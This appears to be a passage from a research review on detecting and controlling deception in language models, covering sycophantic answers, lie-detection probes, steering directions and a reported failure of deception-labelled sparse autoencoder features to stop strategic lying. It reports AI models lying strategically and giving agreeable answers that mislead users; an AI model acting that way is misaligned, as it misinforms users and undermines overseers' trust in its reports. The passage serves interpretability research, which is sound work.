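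Indifference to truth is harder to deal with. The agreeable model in the Istanbul example may have no belief that its answer contradicts, and asking it whether it was truthful may only produce another agreeable answer. A user could still be as misinformed as if the model had lied.

### Detecting a lie without finding its mechanism

None of these probe results identifies a circuit. The attention heads that Pandey found for both sycophancy and instructed lying are closer to one, but honest replies probably depend on them too.

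Interventions suggest that the directions that best detect falsehoods may not be the ones that produce them. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model while it compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and a test of factual knowledge favours directions learned from facts. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports a mismatch between detecting deception and controlling it.

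*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that using sparse autoencoder features already labeled as related to deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. The paper suggests that the automatic labels may be poor, or that strategic deception may arise from computations spread too widely for single features to capture. If the labels are poor, features chosen for their effect on verified lies should work better than features chosen by name. If the computation is spread out, a search over larger groups of model components might succeed. Both experiments would need a set of lies with labels that researchers trust, including some the model told without being instructed to lie.
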